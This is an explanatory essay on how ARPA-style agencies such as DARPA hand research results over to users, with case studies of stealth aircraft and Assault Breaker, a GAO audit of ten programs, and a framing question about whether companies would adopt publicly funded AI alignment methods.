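# Technology transition and the valley of death in ARPA-funded research, and whether publicly funded AI alignment methods would be adopted

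## How ARPA-style agencies work and where the valley of death lies

Technology transition is the handover of a research result to an organization that will develop it further or use it. The valley of death is the stage between a working demonstration and routine use, when neither research funders nor users are willing to pay for the work. Both terms are often applied to ARPA-style agencies, which are public research funders that give program managers on short-term appointments wide discretion over risky, time-limited programs. The original is the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Its imitators include the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) in the US Department of Energy and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

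An ARPA-style agency pays for research up to a demonstration and then depends on others to develop the technology further and put it into use. Publicly funded research on AI alignment, a newer field that looks for ways to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, has the same dependence because a few companies train the most capable models and decide which safety techniques go into them. Nobody yet knows how readily these companies would adopt methods that governments paid for, but ARPA-style agencies offer several decades of cases for comparison.

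### The program and its manager

The US government founded DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union surprised it by launching the Sputnik satellite. DARPA still describes its mission as creating and preventing "technological surprise". Its budget for fiscal year 2026 is $4.322 billion. The Congressional Research Service, in *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2020), credits DARPA-funded research with contributions to precision-guided missiles, stealth, the internet and personal electronics.

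DARPA runs no laboratories. Companies, universities and outside laboratories, which the agency calls performers, do all of the research. A program manager, who usually serves three to five years, designs the program, has the main say in choosing the performers and drops projects that fall behind. Most research agencies rely much more on panels of outside reviewers.

Cheney and Van Atta (2019), in *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, describe how a typical program comes about. The manager hears from the military which new capabilities would be useful, and from researchers what might be possible. Out of this the manager builds a set of projects with aggressive technical goals, a deadline and a budget, and then has to convince an office director and finally the director of DARPA. To get approval the manager should be able to answer a list of questions that George Heilmeier, director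 from 1975 to 1977, drew up. What are you trying to do, in words without jargon? How do people do it today? What is new in your approach? Who cares? The rest concern risk, cost, time and the "exams" that would show success. None of them asks who will pay for the thing afterwards. (Cheney and Van Atta warn against generalizing from their nine cases, and several of the people they interviewed thought their own program atypical.)

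Programs stop at a demonstration partly by design. DARPA describes its programs as the research needed to establish proof of concept, and leaves implementation and commercialization to "transition partners". Time is also limited, since four years may be enough to get from an idea to a prototype but is seldom enough to get to a product. Money that continues to fund an old prototype is also unavailable to a new manager. Pentagon leaders have sometimes enforced the limit themselves. Missile defense, one of DARPA's first assignments, stayed at the agency for years until John Foster, then the Pentagon's head of research, moved the program and its staff to the Army.

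Short terms bring in new people with new ideas. But a buyer may need several years to make room in its budget for a prototype, and by then the official who argued for it and knows it best may well have left.

### One prototype on a nine-step scale

Engineers and budget officials rate a technology's maturity using technology readiness levels, a scale that runs from basic principles (1) to a system proven in use (9). The table follows the Pentagon's definitions in *Best Practices* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The example beside them is an imaginary battery pack for soldiers' radios that weighs half as much as current ones.

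| Level | What the developers have | The imaginary battery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles | A paper study of a material that stores unusually much energy |
| 2 | A concept for an application | A design for a radio battery, with no proof that it would work |
| 3 | Laboratory proof of the critical function | One cell charges and discharges on a bench |
| 4 | Basic components that work together in a laboratory | Hand-built cells run with a charge controller |
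| 5 | Components tested with realistic supporting parts in a simulated environment | The cells power a real radio in a climate chamber |
| 6 | A prototype demonstrated in a relevant environment | A complete pack lasts through a simulated patrol |
| 7 | A near-final prototype demonstrated in an operational environment | Soldiers carry the pack on a field exercise |
| 8 | A finished system that has passed its tests | The production version passes the Army's tests |
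| 9 | A system proven in missions | Units use the battery on operations |

The Pentagon's science and technology organizations, including DARPA, are the natural sponsors for the battery up to level 6. They control three budget categories: basic research ($1.5 billion in fiscal year 2006), applied research ($5.2 billion) and advanced technology development ($6.6 billion), which generally covers levels 4 to 6. A fourth category, worth $13.9 billion that year, covers tests of prototypes under realistic operating conditions, roughly level 7. Defense officials told GAO that either the research side or the acquisition side (the offices that buy weapons and equipment) could do this work. The acquisition side traditionally does it and controls the money.

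Suppose the battery has just passed its level 6 test. The DARPA program has met its goal and is over. The office that buys radios could pay for a trial with soldiers, but it has promised to deliver radios at a set cost by a set date, and the old battery works. If the office left the new battery out of its budget plan, it may have no money for it for years. Nobody has worked out how to make ten thousand packs, what each would cost or who would repair them.

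The research team may not know how to answer such questions. Defense Acquisition (2025), a magazine for Pentagon buyers, points out that manufacturing, cost estimation and operator training are often not strengths of a science and technology team. DARPA's Boomerang, a device that detects gunshots by their sound, illustrates the work involved. DARPA got the first version to troops in Iraq within 60 days of an urgent Army request, but it held up badly in the extreme weather. For the second version, military officers working at DARPA helped arrange training, spare parts and maintenance, and made sure that Army buyers knew it was coming. GAO presents this as a success story, based on the account of DARPA's director.

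Transition has no sharp boundary. GAO's *Defense Technology Development* (2013) places it, loosely, where advanced technology development ends and product development begins. GAO reviewed 20 Pentagon programs meant to help technologies make this transition, most of which select fairly mature ones. The programs reported that over 70 percent of their projects had transitioned, but about a quarter of those projects went to places such as test centers for further development, and most of the programs did not track projects after the handover. A project can therefore count as transitioned even if nobody ever uses the result.

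### Why buyers hold back

The Pentagon has long acknowledged the gap. GAO's *Directed Energy Weapons* (2023) says the Pentagon's buyers may require more mature technology than its developers can produce. An earlier GAO description, quoted in Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015), said buyers may want more maturity than the research side is "willing" to provide.

The research side may be unable to carry technologies across the valley of death, or unwilling to, and there is some evidence for each. Research organizations work within fixed budgets and may not have the funds to reach the higher readiness levels, while acquisition programs can command large sums, according to GAO's *Best Practices* (1999). This suggests inability. But in 2006 the Pentagon rejected GAO's recommendation that the research side manage a portion of the prototype money so that it could carry technologies across itself, which suggests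 unwillingness. The Pentagon replied that acquisition programs were better suited because they have the training and discipline to field systems and are responsible for a stable design, a reliable contractor and support over the system's life.

Buyers have reason to be careful. GAO reviewed 52 major weapon programs and found that 90 percent started with immature technologies. Development costs grew by an average of 4.8 percent over the first full estimate in programs that began with mature technologies, and by about 35 percent in those that did not. The F/A-22 fighter is an extreme case. Its cost per aircraft rose 189 percent, largely because of trouble maturing its technology, and the Air Force cut its planned purchase from 648 aircraft to 183.

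These numbers also show that many weapon programs adopted technology too early, then paid to finish it while they were trying to build the product. The missing stage between prototype and product can prevent a technology from being adopted, or it can leave the buyer with development work that the buyer is badly placed to do.

The four companies that GAO compared with the Pentagon (Boeing, IBM, Motorola and 3M) wanted a demonstration in an operational environment before product development began, which was one level higher than the Pentagon's own rule. Their laboratories managed the money until the handover, and the product side could refuse a technology as a customer could. But a company's laboratory and product lines answer to the same chief executive and lose money together, so they have a motive to cooperate that two separate parts of a government department may lack.

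Written agreements between developers and buyers help, but they do not guarantee transition. About a third of the Navy projects due to transition in fiscal year 2005 did not. A Navy official gave GAO the reasons: technologies missed their cost targets, requirements changed, program offices set no money aside, and one office judged a technology too risky compared with the hardware it already had in production. Only the missed cost targets were clearly the developers' responsibility.

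Between 2011 and 2015, Congress gave about $1.3 billion to a Rapid Innovation Program to help technologies get past the valley of death. The program normally spent up to $3 million and two years on each project. GAO's *DOD Rapid Innovation Program* (2015) reports that half of the 44 completed projects that auditors checked had transitioned. More recently, the obstacle seems to have moved to a later stage for some firms. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes a "second valley of death" in which many defense companies can now reach production and win yearly orders, but far fewer get into a program of record, a formally approved acquisition program with its own budget.

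### DARPA's customers and ARPA-E's

DARPA at least shares a department with its most likely customers. The Army, Navy and Air Force buy equipment in huge quantities, and their purchases often create the first market for a DARPA technology. But DARPA has no authority to make them buy. After a program ends, its liaison officers can find the right people in each service, try to persuade them, and negotiate agreements. The agency can also start another program on the same subject, as it did in computing for decades. Occasionally it has supplied early customers itself. DARPA-funded work on chip design at Stanford led to the Sun and Silicon Graphics workstations, and DARPA then helped its own chip researchers acquire them. Much of its computing research reached users through universities and start-ups, without a military buyer taking the lead.

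Congress copied most of the model for energy. It authorized ARPA-E in 2007 and first funded it in 2009. The agency's legal mission is to overcome "long-term and high-risk technology barriers" in areas that industry is unlikely to tackle alone. The National Academies' *Overview of ARPA-E* describes an agency much like DARPA but far smaller. Its program directors serve renewable three-year terms, may depart from reviewers' scores when recommending projects, and must recommend ending projects that fall short. The first call for ideas drew 3,700 concept papers, from which ARPA-E chose 37 projects. The 2005 report that proposed the agency called for its budget to rise to $1 billion a year, but in 2017 the agency received $306 million.

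Congress could not give ARPA-E a customer like the armed services, because the Department of Energy has no counterpart to them. ARPA-E therefore depends on private markets. If it had funded the imaginary battery as storage for the power grid, the developers would have needed investors willing to build a factory, and then power companies willing to replace equipment that already works. Established suppliers would have had good reason to resist. The law directs ARPA-E's program directors to help performers find commercial uses and partners, and each project team writes a plan for reaching the market with advice from the agency's commercialization staff. But ARPA-E cannot commercialize a technology itself, and it has no sister organization with a large purchasing budget.

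DARPA's advantage helps more in some cases than in others. The Pentagon spends about $1 billion a year on directed energy weapons, and its lasers have shot down drones in demonstrations. But GAO found in 2023 that these weapons had trouble getting into acquisition programs, partly because the services had not determined how to use them in missions. The Air Force had not consistently found partners to take the prototypes further. The Air Force has since signed agreements for some of this work. As of August 2025, the Navy had not given GAO the policy documents it had promised.

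### Failure, or the price of risky research

Some people see a low adoption rate as a sign of bad management. The public pays for defense research expecting usable equipment, so a working prototype that is never used is a poor return. The companies in GAO's comparison held themselves to roughly this standard. They expected almost every technology that reached the final stages of development to go into a product, and when too few did, they wanted to know why nobody had stopped the others earlier. DARPA, by contrast, treated transition as a secondary priority, according to GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015).

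Others see low transition rates as an expected result of risky research. The Congressional Research Service describes a culture of risk-taking and tolerance for failure at DARPA, and GAO itself acknowledged in 2013 that research managers must choose between possible breakthroughs and moderate improvements that are more likely to transition. A program manager whose career depended on adoption could raise the rate quickly by funding small upgrades that a service had already asked for. Neil McElroy, the defense secretary at DARPA's founding, wanted an agency to make sure that "no important thing remains undone because it does not fit somebody's mission". The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies quoted him in *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (2001) as a reminder that transition is not the agency's only responsibility. But a project that fits nobody's mission has no buyer waiting when it starts.

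A percentage alone cannot show which of these readings is right, because it combines ideas that did not work with working prototypes that no one adopted, and only working prototypes reach the valley of death.

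## Stealth aircraft and Assault Breaker: DARPA results that needed senior backing

In the late 1970s and early 1980s DARPA successfully demonstrated two systems that the military services had not asked for. Have Blue was a small test aircraft that radar could barely detect, and within a few years it led to the F-117 stealth fighter. Assault Breaker combined a radar, a missile and self-guided warheads to destroy tanks far behind the front. The services adopted some of its components but not the whole system.

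Both programs grew out of the same problem. The Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had many more troops and tanks in Europe than NATO, which planned to stop them with aircraft and short-range nuclear weapons. But Soviet air defenses had proved dangerous to American-made jets over Vietnam and in the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. The Soviet Union had also caught up in long-range nuclear missiles, which made a NATO threat to use nuclear weapons first less believable. *Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Lippitz and colleagues, 2003) is the main account of DARPA's response. DARPA paid for the study, and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center working for the Pentagon, carried it out.

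### The stealth fighter and the Air Force

In 1974 Chuck Myers, who ran air warfare programs in the office of the Pentagon's head of research, proposed a combat aircraft that an enemy could hardly see, hear or pick up on radar. He called it Harvey, after the invisible rabbit in a play and film. Strike aircraft at the time relied on escorts that jammed enemy radar, but Myers wanted his to rely only on its shape and coatings. Some secret reconnaissance aircraft already used similar methods, but nobody was seriously trying to build a weapon that way.

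Malcolm Currie, the Pentagon's head of research, complained in a memo about a lack of innovation and asked for radical proposals. Robert Moore, deputy director of DARPA's Tactical Technology Office, responded by proposing a stealth aircraft. DARPA then paid several aircraft companies for small studies. It left out Lockheed, which it did not think of as a maker of tactical aircraft, and Lockheed had to ask to take part without pay. By the summer of 1975, only Lockheed and Northrop had credible designs.

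Moore, his program manager Ken Perko and DARPA's director George Heilmeier decided that only a flight test would convince anyone. Heilmeier also refused to go ahead without the Air Force, since only the Air Force could turn a test aircraft into a weapon. The Air Force was reluctant. It objected, accurately, that the aircraft would be slow, hard to maneuver, poor in air combat and limited to flying at night. The aircraft might also compete for money with the new fighter that became the F-16, which the Air Force wanted much more.

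Currie took the matter to General David Jones, the Air Force chief of staff, and General Alton Slay, its head of research and development. They agreed that the Air Force would support the demonstrator and help pay for it, provided that the money for stealth did not come out of existing Air Force programs, above all the F-16. The generals still doubted that the aircraft would be worth much. Currie had deliberately gotten to know the service leaders before he needed anything from them, and Van Atta and colleagues think this mattered.

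Lockheed won the contract in 1976, and Have Blue flew successfully in 1977. By then a new administration was in office. William Perry, Currie's successor, moved the project straight into an Air Force acquisition program and gave it four years to deliver operational aircraft. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, agreed that the project's pace should be limited by technology, not funding.

DARPA and the Air Force had split the cost of the demonstrator. A development and prototyping stage would ordinarily have come next, and a project that the Air Force ranked below the F-16 could easily have been cancelled at that point. Perry skipped that stage, and the defense secretary's office covered enough of the program's cost to reduce the effect on the Air Force's other plans.

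Skipping a stage is usually unwise. Among the weapon programs that GAO later reviewed, those that started with immature technology had much larger cost overruns. Perry limited the risk by giving the F-117 a narrow job, which was to attack fixed, heavily defended targets that other aircraft could not safely reach. He also ran the program closely. Every two months he chaired a review panel where he made the decisions without a vote. He told the Air Force's program manager to report any bureaucratic delay, and after he dealt with the first few himself, there were far fewer. Secrecy also helped. According to Cheney and Van Atta, only a dozen or so people in the defense secretary's office, DARPA and the Air Force knew of Have Blue. In Congress, special subcommittees oversaw the F-117, so its rivals had little chance to attack its budget.

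Lockheed delivered the first F-117 in 1981, and the Air Force had deployed 59 by 1990. In the 1991 Gulf War, F-117s hit critical Iraqi targets protected by the same type of Soviet-made defenses that had caused so much trouble in Vietnam. DARPA had also encouraged Northrop, which had lost the 1976 competition, to keep its team together, and that team's later work for DARPA provided technology for the B-2 bomber.

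People still argue about who deserves credit for stealth. Van Atta (2003), in *Technology Convergence and Disruptive Technology*, quotes the rival view that the "Air Force was doing stealth all along". This view has some merit, since Perko had worked on making drones harder to detect at the Air Force before he came to DARPA, though DARPA funded that work. But the Air Force had shown no interest in a stealthy combat aircraft until civilians above it pushed for one.

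### Assault Breaker: five hits and no weapon

A Soviet offensive would have come in waves. GAO's *Decisions To Be Made in Charting Future of DOD's Assault Breaker* (1981) explains that even if NATO stopped the first wave, more tanks would be on their way to the front, and the only way to attack them without nuclear weapons was to send pilots over enemy territory. Analysts working for the Defense Nuclear Agency had predicted in detail how such an offensive would unfold. They concluded that a few nuclear weapons could disrupt it, and that conventional weapons could do the same if they were accurate enough.

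Moore put together a system from ideas that a DARPA colleague, industry and these analysts had offered him. It was meant to work like this:

1. An aircraft carries a radar, Pave Mover, that can pick out moving vehicles deep in enemy territory.
2. The radar sends its data to a center on the ground, which locates and tracks the targets.
3. Soldiers launch a long-range missile toward the area, and Pave Mover corrects its course on the way.
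4. Above the target the missile releases several submunitions, small warheads with their own sensors. Each finds a tank and steers into it.

Most of this technology existed or was nearly ready, and some people thought DARPA should not spend so much on combining it. The Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, disagreed. In 1976 it pointed out that nobody had tried to demonstrate the combination and recommended doing so. Robert Fossum, Heilmeier's successor as DARPA director, approved the program in 1978, although he worried that a system with so many interdependent parts might prove fragile in battle.

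The contractors first improved the separate parts and then joined them in steps. In December 1982, at the White Sands test range in New Mexico, a missile guided by a Pave Mover radar released five submunitions above five tanks scattered in a field, and all five hit.

The five hits on the test range showed that most of the parts could work together, but they could not answer other questions that mattered to a buyer. GAO had warned in February 1981 that the Pentagon still had to find out whether the system was affordable, how it compared with other weapons that could do the job, and how the Army and the Air Force would develop and run it together.

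Joint control was a serious obstacle. Army and Air Force officers cooperated quite well on doctrine, but each service had its own weapons to protect. The Air Force wanted to attack tanks from manned aircraft such as the F-16 and was developing its own anti-armor munitions. The Army was working on rockets, helicopters and guided warheads for its artillery. In 1983, after Congress complained about duplication, the Pentagon set up a group of joint programs based partly on Assault Breaker. James Tegnelia, who had managed Assault Breaker at DARPA, headed an office to see them through, but Assault Breaker still did not survive as a single system.

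The radar did best, becoming JSTARS, an Air Force surveillance aircraft that also sends its data to Army ground stations. Test versions flew 49 combat sorties in the Gulf War. During the battle for Khafji, a Saudi town, one test aircraft spotted 80 Iraqi vehicles heading to join the fighting, and other aircraft stopped them.

The Army and the Air Force were supposed to share the missile, but the Air Force dropped out and developed cruise missiles. The Army continued alone and got ATACMS, a ground-launched missile with a longer range than its existing guns and rockets. It fired 32 of them in the Gulf War at air-defense sites, supply depots, artillery positions and bridges, but none at moving tanks. The warhead was designed for people and equipment and did not contain the tank-seeking submunitions used in the 1982 test.

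Those submunitions had the most trouble reaching the forces. Van Atta and colleagues write in one place that such weapons were just beginning to arrive twenty years after the test, and in another that they had yet to do so. Rules of engagement prohibited firing at a target that nobody had seen and positively identified. The technology also kept changing, which made it hard to settle on a design, and each weapon was expensive, even if the cost per tank destroyed might have been low. A weapon that finds its own targets also reduces the need for manned aircraft, a reason the services were less likely to give in public.

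Van Atta and colleagues compare the two programs on six points:

| | F-117 | Assault Breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Narrow and urgent | Changed during development |
| Competition | Did what existing aircraft could not do | Took over a core job of existing weapons |
| Services involved | Air Force | Army and Air Force |
| Contractors | One | Several for each part |
| Secrecy | Highly secret | Open |
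| Timing | Decision to buy within one administration | Test finished after the first decision makers had left |

With only two cases and six differences between them, we cannot be sure which differences mattered. Competition with existing weapons seems to fit better than the more obvious explanation, the Army and Air Force's failure to cooperate, because JSTARS was the most joint of all the pieces and also the most successful. As a radar aircraft, JSTARS made the Air Force's strike aircraft more useful, as at Khafji, while a missile carrying tank-hunting submunitions would have made them less necessary.

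Assault Breaker may have been useful even without becoming a weapon. There is evidence that the Soviet military knew the weapon was in development and tried out countermeasures in training. A DARPA program that worries an opponent has achieved part of its purpose, even though it would count as a failure if judged by products in use.

### Is a patron enough?

Van Atta and colleagues conclude that a demonstration alone will not get a disruptive technology into use. By "disruptive" they mean that it changes how forces fight, and such technology usually threatens somebody's existing program. They argue that an official above the military services has to make a deal with the leaders of the service involved, protect the funding and keep up the pressure.

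Assault Breaker had such patrons, however. Perry told Congress in 1978 that precision strike from a distance offered the greatest single gain in the strength of American forces. DARPA reported directly to him on the program, and Moore moved up to a Pentagon post where he could watch over it. But Perry left office in January 1981, almost two years before the test at White Sands, and the officials who set up the joint programs in 1983 could not hold the services to the original idea.

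The stealth ship Sea Shadow is perhaps the most telling comparison with the F-117, because the two shared a patron, a company and much of their technology. Lockheed proposed the ship to Perry in 1978. The Navy's leaders did not want it, so Perry ordered them to pay for a full-size version and kept the rest of their shipbuilding budget steady. The ship did very well in two years of tests, but the next administration then reduced funding for a new destroyer. The Navy's leaders took the cut as a way to pay for Sea Shadow and stopped investing in the ship.

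Moore thought in hindsight that DARPA should have been ready to build Have Blue without the Air Force's agreement, because the Air Force would have had to accept the aircraft once it flew past a radar unseen. This is hard to believe, since the Navy dropped Sea Shadow despite its excellent test results. By the time Perry, the F-117's patron, left, the Air Force had an organization preparing to fly the aircraft, with its own wing and crews working out new tactics. Some people in the Air Force now had a stake in the F-117 and could defend it without him.

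DARPA's early drones better illustrate the need for senior backing. In 1977 Heilmeier told Congress that DARPA's small remotely piloted aircraft were ready for the services to take over. Perry believed the services were making good progress and left them to it. The Army kept adding requirements to its version, Aquila, until the cost had grown almost tenfold, and gave up on it in 1987. A senior patron might have prevented this by limiting the requirements, as Perry did with the F-117.

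The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies also describes the case of the M-16 rifle in its 2001 study of DARPA's transition record, which DARPA commissioned. In the early 1960s DARPA spent about $500,000 on a trial of 1,000 light AR-15 rifles in Vietnam, but the Army's chief of staff preferred the heavier M-14. In 1963 Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, stopped production of the M-14 and used its funding to buy AR-15s, which the Army developed into the M-16. The rifle was not very radical, and DARPA had no part in designing it. Even a conventional product may need senior backing if the intended adopter already prefers an alternative.

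The other case is the Javelin anti-tank missile, which grew out of a DARPA concept. The Army's missile command favored a rival design. DARPA and its contractors, Texas Instruments and Hughes, kept promoting theirs, and it won a shoot-off. No defense secretary had to step in, but the Army already wanted a better anti-tank missile and only had to change its choice of design.

A senior backer can also come from the organization that would adopt the technology. Admiral Mike Boorda, the head of the Navy, asked DARPA in the 1990s to help develop the Arsenal Ship, a cheap vessel carrying many missiles, because he doubted that the Navy would accept it. He died in office, and the Navy canceled the ship under his successor.

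A patron seems to matter most when the adopter prefers something else, and seems to help only if the support lasts until people inside the adopter want the result themselves. The patron also needs authority over the adopter. Perry and McNamara could redirect a military service's money, but no official can do this to a private AI developer unless a law allows it.

### How typical are these cases?

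Most DARPA products that the services adopt do not need anyone to force their adoption. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies found 124 unclassified products that had reached the services in forty years, or about three a year. A military customer provided the main push for roughly three quarters of the 50 or so products from the 1990s. Stealth and the M-16 belong to the smaller group that began with an idea and then had to find a military customer.

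DARPA's products of the 1990s reached the military services in three ways. About 60 percent went straight to the offices that buy equipment. Another 30 percent went through companies that invested their own money, often because they could also sell to civilians. Uncooled infrared sensors, for example, were an option on the 2000 Cadillac DeVille. The remaining 10 percent went to a service laboratory for more work, and these had the least impact on average.

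The Potomac researchers used several measures of DARPA's success because they did not think a single number could capture it. They looked at how many products DARPA had delivered, what share of its programs delivered one, and how good the products were, which they rated by effect on the military. They also took into account DARPA's other duties and the conditions it worked under. Only six products in forty years got the top rating, "disruptive", and none of these came from the 1990s. Stealth is one of the six. ATACMS is another, which is odd because the 2003 study describes the same missile as a fragment of Assault Breaker, a much more ambitious system. The Potomac ratings therefore place Assault Breaker among DARPA's greatest successes, even though it largely failed to achieve what its designers wanted.

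The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies estimated DARPA's success rate by following 18 programs started around fiscal year 1991, rather than selecting known successes. Twelve of the 18, or 67 percent, led to a product that the services adopted. The researchers had expected about 25 percent, which is close to figures from private industry. They offered two explanations for the higher rate. Half of the programs were either direct attempts to get a technology into use or consortia with companies, which may take fewer risks, and without these the rate falls to 56 percent. The researchers had also searched harder for results from this year than from any other. Their generous definition of success probably raised the rate too, because they counted a product once a major development program had adopted it, even if no soldier had used it yet.

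The famous cases are probably a biased sample. Van Atta and colleagues say they worked backwards from the strengths of American forces to DARPA's part in them. They included failures such as Sea Shadow, which makes their study more useful than a collection of success stories. But they relied heavily on interviews with Currie, Perry, Heilmeier and Moore, so the evidence that senior officials made the difference comes largely from those officials. Cheney and Van Atta add that DARPA publicizes its successes more than its failures, and that the programs people know about may differ from the rest.

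The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies had the same problem with prototypes. Nearly all the adopted products had gone through a prototype demonstration, but the researchers had not documented the failures, so they could not rule out that every failed program had built a prototype too. Nobody seems to have counted the failed programs that had senior backing, including the bad ideas that are now forgotten. The 1991 programs avoid this bias, but none of their products was disruptive, so they cannot show how often a technology like stealth fails to be adopted.

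## Ten DARPA programs compared by government auditors

A November 2015 GAO audit of DARPA avoids the problem of choosing cases for their fame, as historians of stealth and Assault Breaker did. The auditors started with the 150 programs that DARPA had successfully completed between fiscal years 2010 and 2014. They compared ten randomly drawn programs, five that had transitioned and five that had not, to look for what separated the two groups.

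The ten programs covered very different technologies. Predicting Health and Disease tried to detect infections before people felt ill. TRANSTAC developed a speech translator for troops. Quint Networking Technology worked on a data link between aircraft, weapons and soldiers on the ground, and another program developed an underwater navigation system.

All 150 programs had run to completion, so the sample excludes projects that DARPA abandoned. The audit is therefore more informative about the valley of death, which comes after the research is done, than about how often DARPA's ideas work.

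### What DARPA counts as a transition

GAO could not reliably determine how many of the 150 programs had transitioned. DARPA did not define or assess outcomes consistently, partly because of weaknesses in how it tracked them. In the sample of ten, three of DARPA's records were wrong. GAO still said that DARPA had had success with transition since 2010, but it could not say how much.

DARPA also defined transition broadly. It recognized eight kinds of outcome as a transition, including use of the result in another DARPA program, so a technology could count as transitioned without leaving the agency.

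There is a reasonable case for counting such results, because some technologies need several programs. *Is Your Tech Vision Crazy Enough?* (Zoldi, 2026) reports a May 2026 talk in which DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, described the agency's work on an optical atomic clock. The clock took four successive attempts to mature enough to move to the private sector, where a publicly traded company eventually acquired it. Calling the first three attempts failures would be harsh. But if each was a separate program that fed the next, DARPA could have recorded three transitions before anyone outside the agency had a clock to use.

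The Potomac Institute's earlier count was stricter in this respect because it required a product that the military services had adopted. The two sets of results are therefore hard to compare.

### Four factors

GAO identified four factors that contributed to transition. The table applies them to the imaginary radio battery that weighs half as much as current ones.

| Factor | When GAO generally saw it | What it might mean for the battery |
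|---|---|---|
| Military or commercial demand | At the start | Infantry units have asked for lighter radios, or a maker of power tools wants the cells |
| A link to research in which DARPA has a sustained interest | At the start | DARPA has funded battery chemistry for years and expects to continue |
| Collaboration with the organizations that might take over the technology | During the program | Engineers from the Army's radio office attend the tests and comment on the design |
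| Achievement of the technical goals | During the program | The pack really does weigh half as much |

GAO considered demand and sustained interest the most important factors. If GAO was right, a program's chances of transition depend heavily on conditions that someone could check before DARPA spends much money.

Technical success mattered less than one might expect. Predicting Health and Disease met its goals but found no user, while two other programs only partly met theirs and transitioned anyway. One reason is that DARPA sets its goals very high. A battery that is 30 percent lighter instead of the intended 50 percent may still be much better than the one soldiers carry now. But even a battery that meets the target has no buyer if everyone is content with the old one.

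Demand is a plausible explanation for the difference, but it is easier to recognize in hindsight. An organization's early interest can look like real demand if it later adopts the technology, and like politeness if it doesn't. GAO reported that demand was generally evident when a program started, which partly addresses this problem, but the auditors were reading the documents years later and knew how each program had ended.

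The case for sustained interest has a different weakness. An area that DARPA continues to fund has other DARPA programs in it, and handing a result to one of those counts as a transition. If any of the five successes transitioned this way, sustained interest would look more important than it was for getting technology to outside users. Long-term funding could still help a technology survive, since a second DARPA program might keep the researchers together while a military service waits for money, which can take almost two years.

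### How much ten programs can prove

The even split between the two groups does not show how often DARPA programs succeed, because GAO considered outcomes when it chose the ten. Even if it had not, five successes in ten would be consistent with a true success rate of roughly 20 to 80 percent among all 150 programs.

The four factors are also less certain than they look, because a feature that made no difference to transition could still match the outcomes by luck. Suppose five of the ten programs had such a feature. The chance that these would be exactly the five that transitioned is 1 in 252, because there are 252 ways to choose five programs from ten. A perfect match would therefore be impressive, but the chance that at least four of the five would have transitioned is about one in ten. Auditors who look through enough possible features will probably find one that matches this well by luck.

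GAO derived its factors from the same ten programs it used to illustrate them. Other programs might have produced a different list, or the same list in a different order. The factors are also likely to occur together, since an organization that wants a technology will usually make time to work with its developers. With only ten cases, it is hard to tell whether collaboration helped or was just a sign of demand.

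One program met its goals but found no user, so technical success does not guarantee transition. Two others fell short of their goals and still transitioned, so full technical success is not always necessary. These counterexamples hold however small the sample is, provided that GAO classified the three programs correctly.

### What GAO asked for, and the Pentagon's reply

GAO found that DARPA's leaders left transition largely to individual program managers but gave them little training for it. The leaders' regular program reviews did not consistently cover transition plans. DARPA had also stayed out of most of the Pentagon's special transition programs, apart from the small-business programs that federal law requires. It told GAO that the transition programs' requirements were difficult to meet within the three to five years a DARPA program usually lasts.

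GAO made three recommendations, all addressed to the defense secretary, who was to direct DARPA's director:

| Recommendation | The Pentagon's answer |
|---|---|
| Assess each program's transition strategy in the reviews that already assess its technical progress | The director already discusses transition throughout a program, and a support office helps managers and records the final outcome |
| Require and offer more training in transition for program managers | Training tailored to each program is better, given how briefly managers stay |
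| Publish more technical data from completed programs in DARPA's Open Catalog and other government collections | DARPA should not have to use these collections |

The Pentagon partly agreed with the first two recommendations, on reviews and training, when the audit came out, but in August 2016 it told GAO that it would not order DARPA to carry out either. It had rejected the recommendation on technical data from the beginning. In June 2017 and again in June 2018, DARPA representatives said they planned no further action. GAO then closed the first two recommendations as "not implemented", the status it also gave the one on technical data.

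By June 2018, DARPA had moved the people who helped program managers with transition onto the director's immediate staff. This gave them better access to the director, but it did not make it mandatory to review each program's transition strategy.

The Pentagon's answer on reviews is not very convincing. It relied partly on an office that tracked the final status of programs, and GAO had just found mistakes in three out of ten records. The answer on training is more convincing. General courses on military purchasing could take up much of a short appointment, and much of their content would be irrelevant to managers whose technology is likely to reach users through a company. But managers with short appointments also have little time to learn from their own mistakes.

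Regular reviews could also push managers toward safe projects with an obvious customer, a drawback GAO does not discuss in its summary. Stealth would have done badly in such a review in 1975. GAO partly allowed for this by recommending an assessment without a minimum score and acknowledging that individual programs might need criteria other than its four factors.

An earlier recommendation, from 2013, ended the same way. GAO had asked the Pentagon to require its transition programs to track technologies after the handover and find out whether they benefited anyone. The Pentagon replied that this would take too much work for hundreds of projects, but that it would continue to look at some results "anecdotally" three, five or even ten years later. A planned handbook of best practices might have met part of the request, but by August 2018 the Pentagon no longer expected to issue it.

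The Pentagon did accept GAO's other 2013 recommendation, to make wider use of written transition agreements and similar tools. In January 2015 it told the services' heads of science and technology to report their major transitions, and those planned for the next year, at annual reviews. These reports can show that a handover took place, but the reporting requirement does not include checking five years later whether the equipment is in use.

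### DARPA's newer transition council

DARPA has since become more critical of leaving transition to program managers. When asked at a meeting for potential performers why its work on resilient software had not had more effect, DARPA (2024) answered that a manager has to persuade those who set military requirements, those who control the money and those who would use the technology. This takes so much effort that "only one or two programs can push that all the way through".

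DARPA now has a transition support group inside its Adaptive Capabilities Office, and a Transition Council that can approve more money for an existing program. A program qualifies if it has achieved what DARPA calls its "technical miracle" and needs help to spread the result. DARPA also wants its director to take some technologies directly to the deputy secretary of defense, so that managers do not have to persuade each office on the way up. Currie and Perry got stealth into the Air Force in a similar way, but DARPA intends to make it routine.

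The council partly addresses a gap that GAO identified, since senior officials now make decisions about transition. But they decide after the technology works, whereas the two factors GAO considered most important were generally visible at the start. More money could help the imaginary battery get through a field trial, for example, but it would have done less for Predicting Health and Disease if nobody wanted that program's result.

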